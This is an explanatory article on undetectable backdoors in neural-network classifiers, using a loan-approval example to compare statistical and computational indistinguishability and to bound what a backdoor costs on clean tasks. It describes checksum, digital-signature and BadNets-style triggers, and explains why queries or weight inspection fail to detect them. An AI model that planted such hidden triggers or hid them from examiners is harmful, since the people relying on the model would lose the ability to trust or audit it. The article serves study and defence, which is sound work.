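# Statistical and computational indistinguishability as measures of what a neural-network backdoor costs on clean tasks

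## What a planted backdoor is and what counts as clean-task cost

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets the person who planted it change the model's output on inputs they choose. On ordinary inputs, the model behaves as its user expects. For years, some researchers planted backdoors in neural networks, often by corrupting the training data, while others built detectors to find them. Cryptographers have since proved that, for certain kinds of network and under stated assumptions, no test of a given kind can tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor.

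If a backdoor lowered a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs, the loss would reveal the tampering. A theorem that one cannot tell the backdoored network from a clean one therefore suggests that the backdoor has no clean-task cost. How far that conclusion holds depends on how the theorem defines "cannot tell" and on what counts as a cost.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm, "Snoogle", to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank holds back some labelled records, runs the classifier on them and counts the errors. Ten thousand records are enough to estimate accuracy to within about one percentage point, so the firm would struggle to lie about it. But the firm may have built the classifier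 so that a tiny change to an application, such as in the last digits of the amount, always produces an approval. It could then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to change.

The held-out records don't reveal the backdoor because they are ordinary applications, whereas the firm's customers use a secret to choose theirs. If one ordinary application in a billion happens to contain the triggering pattern, the chance that ten thousand held-out records include even one such application is at most one in a hundred thousand. Because the pattern is so rare, it also has almost no effect on the bank's accuracy figure.

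### Training, planting and activating

Three algorithms make the example precise. The honest training algorithm is the procedure the bank asked for. It draws labelled examples from the data distribution and returns a classifier h, which maps every input to −1 or 1 (refuse or approve). The backdoored training algorithm draws from the same distribution but returns two things, a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key. The activation procedure takes an input x together with the key and returns a second input x′ such that

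- x′ lies within a fixed distance γ of x, and
- h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

Goldwasser and colleagues require all three to run in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They also give a version for models that output a number between −1 and 1. In that version, the key holder chooses one of the two extremes, and the activated input must bring the output close to it. The key separates a backdoor from an ordinary adversarial example (a slightly altered input that a model happens to get wrong), which anybody might find and exploit.

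This definition does not require a backdoored classifier to be accurate on the clean task. For example, a classifier that outputs the sign of the first input coordinate and ignores everything else is useless for lending. It still meets the definition if distance means the number of altered coordinates, because flipping that one sign changes the output. Any assurance of accuracy must come from a separate requirement that the models from the backdoored training algorithm be indistinguishable from those of the honest one.

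Training involves random choices, such as which examples the algorithm draws and where the weights start, so two honest runs will usually end in different weights and disagree on some inputs. A bank that trains its own classifier and finds that every weight differs from the firm's therefore learns nothing about whether the firm planted a backdoor. For this reason, indistinguishability compares distributions over models rather than individual models. The honest training algorithm defines one distribution, the backdoored algorithm defines another, and the bank holds a single draw from one of them. The formal definition uses one such pair of distributions for each value of a size parameter n, which can be thought of as the input dimension or the number of training examples, and the theorems describe what happens as n grows.

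### Telling two distributions apart

A distinguisher is a test that takes a model and classifies it as honest or backdoored. Its advantage is the absolute difference between the probability that it flags a backdoored model as backdoored and the probability that it flags an honest one. A test that always answers "backdoored" catches every backdoored model but has zero advantage, because it also flags every honest model.

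If the honest distribution is a fair coin and the backdoored one is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a tester who sees one toss and answers "backdoored" on heads has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. No other rule does better. This best possible advantage is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which also equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, calculates that the distance is |p − q| for coins with heads probabilities p and q. The course notes *Lecture 11* describe the same quantity through a guessing game. If someone picks one of the two distributions by a fair toss and shows a single sample from it, the best guesser wins with probability one half plus half the distance, which is 55% for these coins.

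The tester does better with more tosses. If the second coin lands heads with probability ½ + ε, Tulsiani shows that a test needs at least 8/(25ε²) tosses to identify either coin correctly at least 90% of the time. That is 32 tosses for ε = 0.1 and 3,200 for ε = 0.01. A constant multiple of 1/ε² tosses is also enough, so a small advantage on one sample becomes near certainty with enough samples. University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a source produces eight-bit strings whose second bit is always zero. Checking whether that bit is zero distinguishes the source from truly random strings with an advantage of one half on a single string and about 0.999999 on twenty.

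In a test for backdoors, each sample is a whole model. A bank that buys one classifier has one sample. A regulator who collects a thousand classifiers that the same firm trained independently has a thousand samples, and could catch the firm planting backdoors when the bank could not.

How small an advantage must be therefore depends on how many samples a tester might gather. Cryptographers require the advantage to be negligible, meaning that for every power of n, it falls below one over that power once n is large enough. Wichs and Kiffer (2017), in *Lecture 4*, give 2⁻ⁿ as an example of a negligible function, and 1/log n and 1/n² as examples of functions that are not negligible. A vanishing advantage meets a weaker requirement, since it only has to tend to zero, however slowly.

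| Advantage | At n = 1,000 | At n = 1,000,000 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/log₂ n | 0.10 | 0.05 | vanishing only |
| 1/√n | 0.032 | 0.001 | vanishing only |
| 1/n² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² | vanishing only |
| 2⁻ⁿ | about 10⁻³⁰¹ | about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | negligible |

When n = 1,000, an advantage of 1/√n is about three percentage points, and a tester who can repeat the test on a few thousand independent models will usually get the answer right. If the advantage is 2⁻ⁿ, repeating the test on any polynomial number of models doesn't help, because a negligible quantity multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

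"Negligible" describes how a function behaves as n grows, and doesn't limit its value at any particular n. For example, a function that equals one half up to n = 1,000,000 and 2⁻ⁿ after that is negligible by the definition. A bank can therefore use the theorem to calculate a numerical bound for its own network only if the proof supplies the function.

The coins conceal one more distinction, since the best test on a coin toss takes no effort. For larger objects the best test may exist and be hopelessly slow. The University of Ottawa notes explain this with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer one that looks random. Take a seed of 1,024 bits. A tester with unlimited time could list all the outputs that the generator can produce, at most 2¹⁰²⁴ of them, and check whether a given string is on the list. Every output of the generator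 is on it, and at most half of all strings of the greater length are, so this test has an advantage of at least one half. The total variation distance is at least one half too. Yet nobody could ever run the test, and if the generator is a good one, every test that people could run has a negligible advantage. (The "if" is a real one. Most computer scientists believe that such generators exist, but there is no proof.)

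Backdoored models can resemble honest ones in two senses. Their distributions are statistically close if the total variation distance between them is small, in which case no test can reliably tell them apart, however long it runs. They are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time distinguisher has a negligible advantage, which is possible even when the total variation distance is close to its maximum of 1. A negligible total variation distance implies computational indistinguishability, but the generator is a counterexample to the converse. Either notion can apply to a tester who reads the model's weights or to one who can only query it.

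### What "no clean-task cost" can mean

Clean-task accuracy is the probability that a model is right on an input from the ordinary data distribution. The clean-task cost of a backdoor is the accuracy a user loses by having the backdoored model instead of the honest one. For two given models, this is the honest model's accuracy minus the backdoored model's. But both training algorithms are random, so there is no single honest model to compare against, and the claim that a backdoor has no clean-task cost could mean any of three things.

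The claim that a backdoor does not reduce accuracy on clean tasks may refer only to averages, meaning that over many training runs, the backdoored models have the same mean accuracy as the honest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues define a similar, weak form of undetectability for an observer who sees only summary statistics such as the expected loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions). Equal averages may not reassure a user who receives only one model. For example, suppose the honest training algorithm always produces a classifier that is right 90% of the time, while the backdoored one produces a classifier that is right 95% of the time in nine runs out of ten and 45% in the tenth. Both average 90%, but one user in ten receives a model that is wrong more often than it is right.

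The claim may instead be about reliability, that the chance of a bad run is low. The standard form in learning theory is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee: except with probability δ, the trained model's expected loss is within ε of the best that a chosen class of rules could achieve. Here ε is the tolerated excess loss, and δ limits how often a run may exceed it. If δ is small, the guarantee excludes the disastrous tenth run, but it still allows a modest loss in every run. For example, if untampered models reach 95% accuracy and the guarantee requires only 90%, a tampered model that always scores 91% meets the guarantee despite being four points less accurate.

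The remaining claim is agreement, meaning that the backdoored model gives the same answer as one particular honest model on almost every input. The simplest construction in Goldwasser and colleagues has this property. It adds a checksum to a finished network N. The tamperer divides the input coordinates into n groups and draws one secret bit for each group, and the checksum holds when the parity of the signs in every group matches that group's secret bit. The new network outputs exactly what N would have output unless the checksum holds, in which case the output follows the sign of one designated coordinate. For any given input, the checksum holds by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the choice of the secret, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest values of n such as 2,048. Someone who knows the secret can make the checksum hold and choose the output by changing the signs of at most n + 1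 coordinates.

The probability 2⁻ⁿ is for a fixed input and a random secret. If every number in the bank's records is positive, all the records have the same parities, so the checksum fires on all of them or none, and 2⁻ⁿ is the chance that the classifier is completely ruined. That chance is negligible when n is in the thousands. If the error were merely vanishing rather than exponentially small, it would matter whether it was spread thinly over all runs or concentrated in a few.

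Agreement is the most demanding of these claims in one respect. If two models differ on a share η of ordinary inputs, their accuracies differ by at most η, so backdoored models that almost always agree with models from the honest training algorithm have nearly the same average accuracy and reliability as that algorithm's models. Similar accuracy does not guarantee agreement, however. Two honest classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs, and a backdoored model that was a perfect statistical match for honest ones might disagree with any given one of them just as often. Agreement also does not guarantee good accuracy, because a backdoored network that agrees with a poor original will perform about as poorly.

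None of this measures the memory and computing time needed to run the model. The checksum adds computation, and so does the digital-signature check that Goldwasser and colleagues use instead so that people who see activated inputs cannot make their own. In one version of the signature check, a network of depth d becomes a network of depth d or 4, whichever is larger. A network of depth 4 or more therefore gets no deeper, but it gains units that run alongside the original ones. A further transformation, which makes a network immune to later adjustment by gradient descent (the usual step-by-step method of training), adds one layer and may multiply the network's size by a constant. The bank would need more memory and computing time for every application it processes, but its error count on the held-out records would look the same.

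## What closeness of distributions guarantees about accuracy

A proof that backdoored models are close to honest ones lets the bank bound how much accuracy it could lose without knowing how the backdoor works. Statistical closeness gives this bound almost immediately. Computational indistinguishability gives nearly the same bound, but the proof has to use a test that can be run in a reasonable time.

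### When no test can tell the models apart

Let ε be the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models. A tester could use any yes-or-no property of a model to tell the two apart, by flagging the models that have it. Since no tester has an advantage above ε, the probability that a model has the property differs by at most ε between the two distributions. This applies to properties such as "has accuracy below 90%" and also to properties that no computer could feasibly check.

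For example, suppose ε = 0.03 and honest training produces a classifier below 90% accuracy in 1% of runs. Backdoored training then does so in at most 4% of runs. Average accuracy also falls by at most ε, because accuracy lies between 0 and 1 and only a share ε of the probability moves from some models to others. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, use this to conclude that if an honest classifier of cats and dogs is 99% accurate, the backdoored one is at least 99% − ε accurate. That figure is best read as an average over training runs, since a share ε of the runs may produce a far worse model.

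A coupling shows where the loss can occur. It is a way of drawing two random objects together so that each keeps its own distribution. To couple the fair coin and the 60% coin from earlier, we draw one number uniformly between 0 and 1. The fair coin lands heads if the number is below 0.5, and the other lands heads if it is below 0.6. Each coin still lands heads with the right probability, and the two results differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6. That happens 10% of the time, which is exactly the total variation distance.

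The same method works for models. For each possible model, the honest and backdoored algorithms share the smaller of the two probabilities they give it, and these shared parts add up to 1 − ε. We can therefore draw one model from the shared part with probability 1 − ε and use it for both algorithms, so that the honest and backdoored models have identical weights. Otherwise, we draw a separate model for each algorithm from the rest of its distribution.

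Identical models have identical accuracy, so the average drop in accuracy comes entirely from the share ε of draws in which the models differ. If honest models score at most 95% and backdoored models score at least 50%, the average drop is at most 0.45ε, or 1.35 percentage points when ε = 0.03.

The coupling is only a device for reasoning. The firm doesn't draw its models in pairs, and the bank can't obtain the honest counterpart of the model it received by training a classifier itself, because that classifier would be an independent draw.

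### A test with one labelled example

Computational indistinguishability limits only what efficient testers can distinguish, so a bound on accuracy has to come from an efficient test. It is enough for the tester to draw one labelled example from the data distribution, run the model on it, and output 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

For any given model, the probability of a 1 is the model's accuracy. When the model is itself a random draw from a training algorithm, the probability of a 1 is the average accuracy over training runs. The difference between the two probabilities can't exceed the best efficient tester's advantage, so

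average honest accuracy − average backdoored accuracy ≤ advantage.

If no efficient tester can tell backdoored networks from clean ones with an advantage above one in a billion, the backdoor reduces the number of correct answers by at most one per billion on average.

The argument assumes that the tester can run the model and draw labelled examples, both in polynomial time. The first assumption is rarely in doubt for a neural network. The second holds for a bank with a file of old loans, but it is an addition to the formal definition in Goldwasser and colleagues, which gives the tester the model and doesn't mention labelled data. For applications filed in some future recession, nobody has examples to draw. (Cryptographers often allow a tester to carry a fixed piece of advice for each n. Under that convention the assumption is unnecessary, because on at least one example the gap is as large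 as the average gap, and the tester can carry that example.)

Goldwasser and colleagues reach the same conclusion without spelling out the test. They write that if the honest algorithm's classifiers are highly accurate, the backdoored algorithm's must be too, so backdoored inputs must be vanishingly rare in the data distribution. How rare they must be depends on the honest classifiers' accuracy, because every ordinary input that triggers the backdoor and gets a wrong answer counts as an error. If honest accuracy is 99.99%, such inputs must be very rare, but if it is 90%, they could make up a tenth of all ordinary inputs without lowering the average, provided that the model was right everywhere else.

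### Bad runs

In the earlier example, where honest classifiers always score 90% and backdoored ones score 95% or occasionally 45%, the averages are equal and the one-example tester has no advantage. But a tester with 10,000 labelled examples could separate the two kinds almost perfectly by flagging every model that scored below 88% or above 92%.

To get a general bound, choose an accuracy level a and a slack d. The tester runs the model on N fresh examples and flags it if the share of right answers is below a. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far this share can stray from the model's true accuracy. The probability that it is too high by d or more is at most exp(−2Nd²), and the same limit applies to its being too low. It follows that:

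- a backdoored model whose true accuracy is below a − d escapes the flag with probability at most exp(−2Nd²);
- an honest model whose true accuracy is at least a + d gets a flag with probability at most exp(−2Nd²); and
- the tester's probability of flagging a backdoored model exceeds that of flagging an honest one by no more than the advantage.

Together these give

Pr[backdoored accuracy < a − d] ≤ Pr[honest accuracy < a + d] + advantage + 2 exp(−2Nd²).

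With N = 10,000 and d = 0.02, the exponent is −8 and the last term is about 0.0007. Suppose the honest algorithm never produces a classifier below 95%. Then, with a = 93%, the probability that the backdoored algorithm produces one below 91% is at most about 1 in 1,500 plus the advantage. The four-point gap between 95% and 91% comes from the slack. Halving d to 0.01 with the same N raises the last term to 0.27, which makes the bound nearly useless. With 100,000 examples and d still at 0.01, that term falls to about four in a billion.

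Nobody needs to have these examples, because the tester is hypothetical. N can be any polynomial in the size parameter n, because indistinguishability means that every polynomial-time tester fails. For instance, if N = n² and d = 1/√n, the last term is 2 exp(−2n), which is negligible, and the slack shrinks to zero as n grows. But for a network of fixed size, the bound on the advantage has to hold for a tester that runs the model N times, so a larger N needs a stronger assumption.

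If the distributions of backdoored and honestly trained models are within statistical distance ε, the probability that a backdoored model's accuracy is below a is at most ε more than the same probability for an honestly trained model. This bound needs no slack for measurement error, because statistical closeness applies to every property of the model, including those that no one can measure exactly.

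By the same reasoning, a tester can use an accuracy gap to detect backdoored models. If backdoored models are on average one percentage point less accurate than honest ones, the one-example tester has an advantage of 0.01, so no proof can show that every efficient tester has a smaller advantage. Testing on more examples helps if accuracy hardly varies between training runs. For example, if honest models always have 95% accuracy and backdoored ones 94%, a tester who measures a model's accuracy on 100,000 examples and calls it backdoored if the result is below 94.5% has an advantage of at least 0.98. If honest models' accuracy varies by several points between runs, extra examples help much less, and the tester needs more models instead.

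The direction of the gap doesn't matter, so a backdoor that made classifiers a percentage point more accurate would be just as easy to detect. A researcher who measures a real gap in an experiment has shown that the two sets of models are distinguishable at that network size. An indistinguishability theorem may still hold for larger networks, or for a different choice of honest models.

### Properties that no efficient test can check

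Statistical and computational indistinguishability give similar protection for accuracy on ordinary inputs, but they differ sharply on properties that take too long to check. Goldwasser and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a training algorithm produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and someone plants a backdoor that is undetectable relative to that algorithm. Every input to the backdoored classifier then has an adversarial example nearby, because the key holder can produce one. Yet no efficient tester can tell this classifier from a perfectly robust one.

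Here, honest training produces a model that has an adversarial example with probability 0, and backdoored training does so with probability 1. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore 1, the maximum. A tester with unlimited time could tell the models apart by trying every small change to an input.

If the statistical distance between backdoored and honest models is ε, and the backdoored models always contain some kind of adversarial input, then honest models must contain it with probability at least 1 − ε. Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor of this kind. Its key holder can take any input and find a different one that the network maps to almost the same output (a collision). Honest networks of the same design contain collisions too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find them. The tamperer's extra power comes from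 the key, which is not part of the model, so closeness between models doesn't limit what the key holder can do.

Efficient testers may also be unable to check some properties that matter more directly to a bank. The bank can measure accuracy for applicants under 25, or for any other group it can name and has enough records of, and computational indistinguishability covers each of these groups. But if the records contain 100 yes-or-no attributes, and a group can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each one, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible groups. There may be no efficient way to find out whether the classifier is usually wrong on at least one of them. Statistical closeness still applies here, so if honest classifiers never have such a group, backdoored ones have one with probability at most ε.

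### Why the error rate matters as much as the kind of closeness

Statistical closeness is the stronger guarantee when the errors are equal, since a total variation distance of ε limits every tester, efficient or not, to an advantage of ε. When the errors differ, it may be the weaker one. A backdoor at total variation distance 0.03 has a bound of three percentage points on its average loss of clean-task accuracy. The bound is practically zero for a backdoor at a distance close to 1 if no efficient tester has an advantage above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ against it.

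In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, the statistical distance between backdoored and honest models is roughly √(m/n) when the first layer compresses n inputs to m numbers. This distance is vanishing but not negligible, and they give an efficient test whose distinguishing advantage nearly matches it. By the usual cryptographic standard, the backdoored models are therefore statistically close to honest ones but not computationally indistinguishable from them.

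The size of the error matters more when one firm supplies many models. Suppose the firm trains q classifiers independently, either all honestly or all with backdoors. Cryptographers bound a tester's advantage on the whole batch with a hybrid argument, which replaces one model at a time:

1. Start with a batch of q honest models. Replace the first with a backdoored one, then the second, and so on until all q are backdoored.
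2. If a tester distinguishes the first batch from the last with advantage A, the changes over the q replacements add up to A, so at least one replacement contributes A/q or more.
3. The batches before and after that replacement differ in only one model. A tester who receives a single unknown model can train the other q − 1, put the unknown one in its place and run the batch test. This gives an advantage of at least A/q on a single model.

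The batch advantage is therefore at most q times the single-model advantage. Step 3 works because both training algorithms are efficient and the tester knows them. Only the firm's keys are secret, and the tester can generate new keys for the backdoored models in the batch.

If the single-model advantage is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit for a million models is still only about 2⁻⁸⁰. If it is 0.03, the limit exceeds 1 at the 34th model and becomes uninformative. The accuracy of the batch still falls by at most three points on average, however many models there are, but the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of models. If 3% of the firm's runs produce a useless classifier and a hundred banks buy one each, the chance that at least one bank receives a useless one is about 95%.

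Total variation distance doesn't distinguish rare, severe failures from small changes spread across all models. An algorithm that matches honest training except that it outputs a useless model in 3% of runs can have the same ε as one that slightly changes the probability of every model. The Rényi divergence is better at ruling out rare, severe failures. For each model h, let r(h) be the probability of h under backdoored training divided by its probability under honest training. The Rényi divergence of order 2, written D, is the natural logarithm of the average of r(h)² over models drawn from honest training. If the two distributions are identical, r is always 1 and D is zero.

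Let p be the probability that honest training fails in some specified way, such as by producing a classifier below 90% accuracy. The backdoored algorithm's failure probability is the honest average of a quantity that equals r(h) when h is a failure and 0 otherwise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the square root of p times the average of r². Bogdanov and colleagues use the resulting bound:

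backdoored failure probability ≤ √(exp(D) × p).

The total variation bound on the same probability is p + ε. Comparing the two bounds requires knowing how large ε can be for a given D. As *Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching and Applications to Falcon and Ring Signatures* (2026) explains, *Pinsker's inequality* relates the two quantities, and in the present notation it implies that ε is at most √(D/2). For an honest failure rate of one in a million, the bounds are as follows.

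| Rényi divergence D | Total variation bound, p + √(D/2) | Rényi bound, √(exp(D) × p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000002 | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| 0.000002 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.0002 | 1% | 0.10% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 100% (no information) | 0.27% |

The two bounds cross when D is about two millionths and ε about one in a thousand. The Rényi bound is better for larger divergences, often by a wide margin, but worse for smaller ones, because the square root keeps it at one in a thousand even when the two distributions are identical.

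The Rényi bound remains useful because r is squared before averaging. If honest training failed in one run in a million and the backdoored algorithm failed in 1% of runs, the backdoored algorithm would be 10,000 times as likely to produce a failing model. Those models alone would contribute at least 0.000001 × 10,000² = 100 to the average of r², so D would be at least 4.6.

Bogdanov and colleagues need this bound in their security proof. Their total variation distance tends to zero, but not necessarily at a negligible rate, so it doesn't guarantee that an event with negligible probability under honest weights also has negligible probability under backdoored ones. The Rényi bound guarantees this because the square root of a negligible function is also negligible. Likewise, if honest training produces a bad classifier with only negligible probability, so does backdoored training, as long as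 D stays bounded as n grows.

The divergence also gives a better bound for large batches. *Lattice-Based Vulnerabilities in Lee Metric Post-Quantum Cryptosystems* (2024) lists multiplicativity among the divergence's properties, meaning that the factors exp(D) multiply for independent draws, so a batch of q models has divergence qD. Pinsker's inequality then limits the batch advantage to √(qD/2), which grows with the square root of q. With D = 0.0002, a hundred models give an advantage of at most 0.1, whereas multiplying the single-model limit of 0.01 by a hundred gives the trivial bound of 1. This agrees with the coin example, where a tester needs on the order of 1/ε² tosses to detect a slight bias. When the error consists of a few obviously useless models, on the order of 1/ε models are enough to detect it.

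### From random weights to the trained model

Proofs for networks with random first layers start by showing that the distributions of the random weights are close, because those distributions can be written down. The bank, however, receives a trained model. The data processing inequality implies that the distributions of the trained models are also close. *Average hardness of SIVP for module lattices of fixed rank* (2025) states that an algorithm that processes a single sample from one of two distributions cannot increase the statistical distance between them.

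The coupling draws the honest and tampered weights together so that they are identical with probability 1 − ε. If we then train both networks on the same data with the same random choices, the trained models match whenever the starting weights do, so the distance between the distributions of trained models is at most ε. This bound holds for any number of training steps, even if training greatly magnifies small differences between weights, because it depends only on how often the starting weights are exactly the same.

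The computational version uses a different argument. If a tester could tell the trained models apart, it could also tell tampered random weights from untampered ones, by training a network on top of them and examining the result. Goldwasser and colleagues use this step for networks whose tampered weights are as hard to recognise as certain lattice problems are to solve. The argument requires training to run in polynomial time and the tester to have access to training data.

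In that setting, if the backdoored networks were on average one percentage point less accurate than the honest ones, anyone could train a network on suspect weights, test it on one labelled example and recognise tampered weights with an advantage of 0.01. A loss that stayed at one percentage point as the networks grew would therefore contradict the assumed hardness of the lattice problems.

Both versions of the inequality require the rest of training to follow the same procedure with and without the backdoor, and to make no use of the key. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoored algorithm meets this condition because it changes only how it generates the first layer, not the training data or weight updates. The inequality would not apply if a firm used its key to choose training examples or adjust later layers, however well the starting weights hid the key.

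The inequality doesn't hold in reverse either, because processing can erase differences. Two networks may have weights that are easy to tell apart and still give the same output on every input a tester tries.

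## What the examiner can see: queries or weights

A bank that rents a loan classifier over the internet sees only the answers to the applications it submits. A bank that downloads the classifier can read every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore define undetectability separately for three kinds of access:

- With statistic access, the examiner learns only averages over the data distribution, such as the error rate.
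- With black-box access, the examiner submits inputs of their own choosing and sees the outputs. They can choose each input in light of the earlier answers.
- With white-box access, the examiner receives a complete description of the model, including all its weights and connections.

Undetectability means computational indistinguishability for black-box and white-box access, but the definition for statistic access instead allows a fixed tolerance ε. Goldwasser and colleagues include statistic access for completeness and prove their theorems for the other two.

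Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a backdoor that is undetectable to white-box examiners is also undetectable to black-box ones. The earlier argument with one labelled example shows that black-box undetectability keeps averages such as accuracy close between the clean and backdoored models.

### Averages over the data

A statistical query is a function q of the model's prediction and the true label. The definition requires that, for every q in some chosen set,

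|E[q(h(X), Y)] − E[q(h̃(X), Y)]| ≤ ε,

where h is the honest model, h̃ the backdoored one, and (X, Y) a labelled example from the data distribution. Clean-task accuracy is a single query of this kind, in which q is 1 if the prediction equals the label and 0 otherwise. The weakest level of undetectability therefore already settles the question of average accuracy, as long as the chosen set includes this query. It needs no cryptographic assumption and no argument about what a tester could do.

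Other queries can reveal differences that accuracy hides. Suppose half of all applicants deserve a loan, and two classifiers treat them as follows.

| | Honest classifier | Backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving, approved | 48% | 45% |
| Deserving, refused | 2% | 5% |
| Undeserving, approved | 8% | 5% |
| Undeserving, refused | 42% | 45% |

Both models are right 90% of the time, but the honest one approves 56% of applications and the backdoored one approves 50%. An examiner who asks for the approval rate sees a gap of six percentage points. This is the largest gap any query with values between 0 and 1 can show, because it equals the total variation distance between the two columns.

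An examiner with statistic access to a yes-or-no classifier can learn only these four percentages, because the query function doesn't take the application itself as an input. If two classifiers have the same four percentages, but one spreads its wrongful refusals evenly and the other makes them all in a single postal district, every statistical query returns the same answer for both. A black-box examiner with labelled records from that district would notice the difference.

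Despite its name, statistic-access undetectability is very different from statistical closeness. It restricts the examiner to a few averages, whereas statistical closeness, which Bogdanov and colleagues prove for their backdoor, applies to the full description of the model. Two classifiers can have identical percentages in the table above and still be at total variation distance 1, for example if one has an extra layer.

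### A network with a signature check

Goldwasser and colleagues' construction for black-box undetectability relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check whether a signature is valid for a message. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if nobody without the secret key can efficiently produce a new valid message-signature pair, except with negligible probability, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and cryptographers widely believe they exist.

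The tamperer starts with a classifier h from the honest training algorithm. Its inputs are strings of bits, which the tamperer divides into a long part w, a single bit y, and a final part σ that is as long as a signature. The backdoored classifier is

- h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and
- h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The model contains the verification key, and the signing key is the backdoor key. To get a loan approved, the key holder sets y to 0, signs (w, y) and writes the signature over the last part of the application. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the application, where n is the length of the signature in bits. The signature has to cover y as well as w, because otherwise anyone who saw an activated application could flip y and get the opposite decision.

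Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing activated inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones. The signature check has this property, but an undetectable backdoor can lack it. Their backdoor for random-feature networks is undetectable even to white-box examiners, yet subtracting an original input from its activated version reveals the key.

The proof that queries can't detect the signature check turns a successful examiner into a forger:

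1. The classifiers h and h̃ give the same answer on every input that doesn't contain a valid signature.
2. An examiner who never submits a valid signature therefore gets the same answers from both and reaches the same verdict. The examiner's advantage is at most the probability p that at least one query contains a valid signature.
3. A forger who has only the verification key could train a classifier h, let the examiner query it, check each query with the verification key, and submit the first one that passes. This forger succeeds with probability p.
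4. Since the scheme is unforgeable, p is negligible, and so is the examiner's advantage.

An examiner who makes a million queries is thus no better off than a forger with about the same computing time.

Giving this examiner the weights would not help them find an input on which the two classifiers differ. The only secret is the signing key, which the model doesn't contain, and the forger in the proof already has the verification key. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that no efficient procedure can find such an input, even with the full description of h̃.

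### Agreement with one particular model

The same reasoning bounds the difference in accuracy between the two classifiers. Let η be the probability that an ordinary application contains a valid signature, averaged over the tamperer's choice of keys. A forger could submit an application drawn from the data distribution and succeed with probability η, so η must be negligible if the forger can sample efficiently. The two classifiers agree on all other applications, so their average accuracies differ by at most η. Goldwasser and colleagues can therefore say that the backdoored model generalises just as well as the original.

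η is an average over keys, but the bank's model has one particular key, for which the share of ordinary applications with a valid signature could be higher. By Markov's inequality, that share exceeds √η for at most a fraction √η of keys. If η were 2⁻¹²⁸, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴ over the choice of key, the classifiers would disagree on fewer than one ordinary application in 18 quintillion.

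This also protects groups of applicants that the bank would not think to check. If a group makes up a share g of all applicants and the classifiers disagree on a share η′ of applications, the error rate within the group can rise by at most η′/g. With η′ = 2⁻⁶⁴, the rise is less than one in ten trillion for every group that makes up at least one in a million applicants. Computational indistinguishability alone doesn't guarantee this for all groups at once.

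The agreement can survive further training. Suppose the bank adjusts the network by gradient descent on its own records, none of which contains a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that in most natural versions of the construction, the weights of the signature check then receive a gradient of zero and do not change. The rest of the network should change as h would have, so the bank ends up with the adjusted h plus the same check.

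In the white-box theorem for random-feature networks, the tamperer draws tampered random weights and trains a network on top of them, so there is no untampered original that the network almost always matches. The theorem compares only distributions, so it doesn't limit how often the bank's network disagrees with any given honest network.

The signature check thus allows a more precise statement about accuracy than the backdoor that stays hidden from people with the weights, even though they may be able to spot the signature check. This is because the tamperer starts with an honest model and changes its output only on inputs that nobody can find without the key. Black-box undetectability alone would not be enough, because its definition also compares only distributions, and a backdoor could satisfy it without agreeing with any particular honest model.

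### Backdoors that only some examiners can detect

An examiner who sees only averages cannot detect a backdoor triggered by a fixed visible patch, but one who can query the network can detect it easily. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) describes an early attack of this kind, BadNets, in which the tamperer adds a visible pattern to some training images and mislabels them, so that the network learns to react to the pattern. For example, a classifier that reads scanned loan applications might approve every one with a white square in the bottom corner. If no ordinary application has the square and the classifier otherwise behaves like one without a backdoor, the two have the same accuracy and all other averages. But an examiner who can choose inputs could add the square to a hundred refused applications and see that the classifier now approves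 them all.

Hiding the details of the patch would hardly help the tamperer, because a program could try all 256,000 combinations of 1,000 positions and 256 shades of grey. The checksum described earlier resists this kind of search because its n secret bits allow 2ⁿ possible secrets. Each failed query rules out only one of them, so an examiner with k queries triggers the backdoor with probability at most k/2ⁿ.

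A backdoor that uses a signature check can be undetectable to queries and still be visible in the weights. If the bank and the firm agreed on a network design, the bank can find the extra units that verify signatures by comparing the connections with that design. This test has an advantage of 1. But the bank still could not use the backdoor or produce an input that triggers it. With the checksum, someone who reads the network can recover the secret bits and trigger the backdoor at will.

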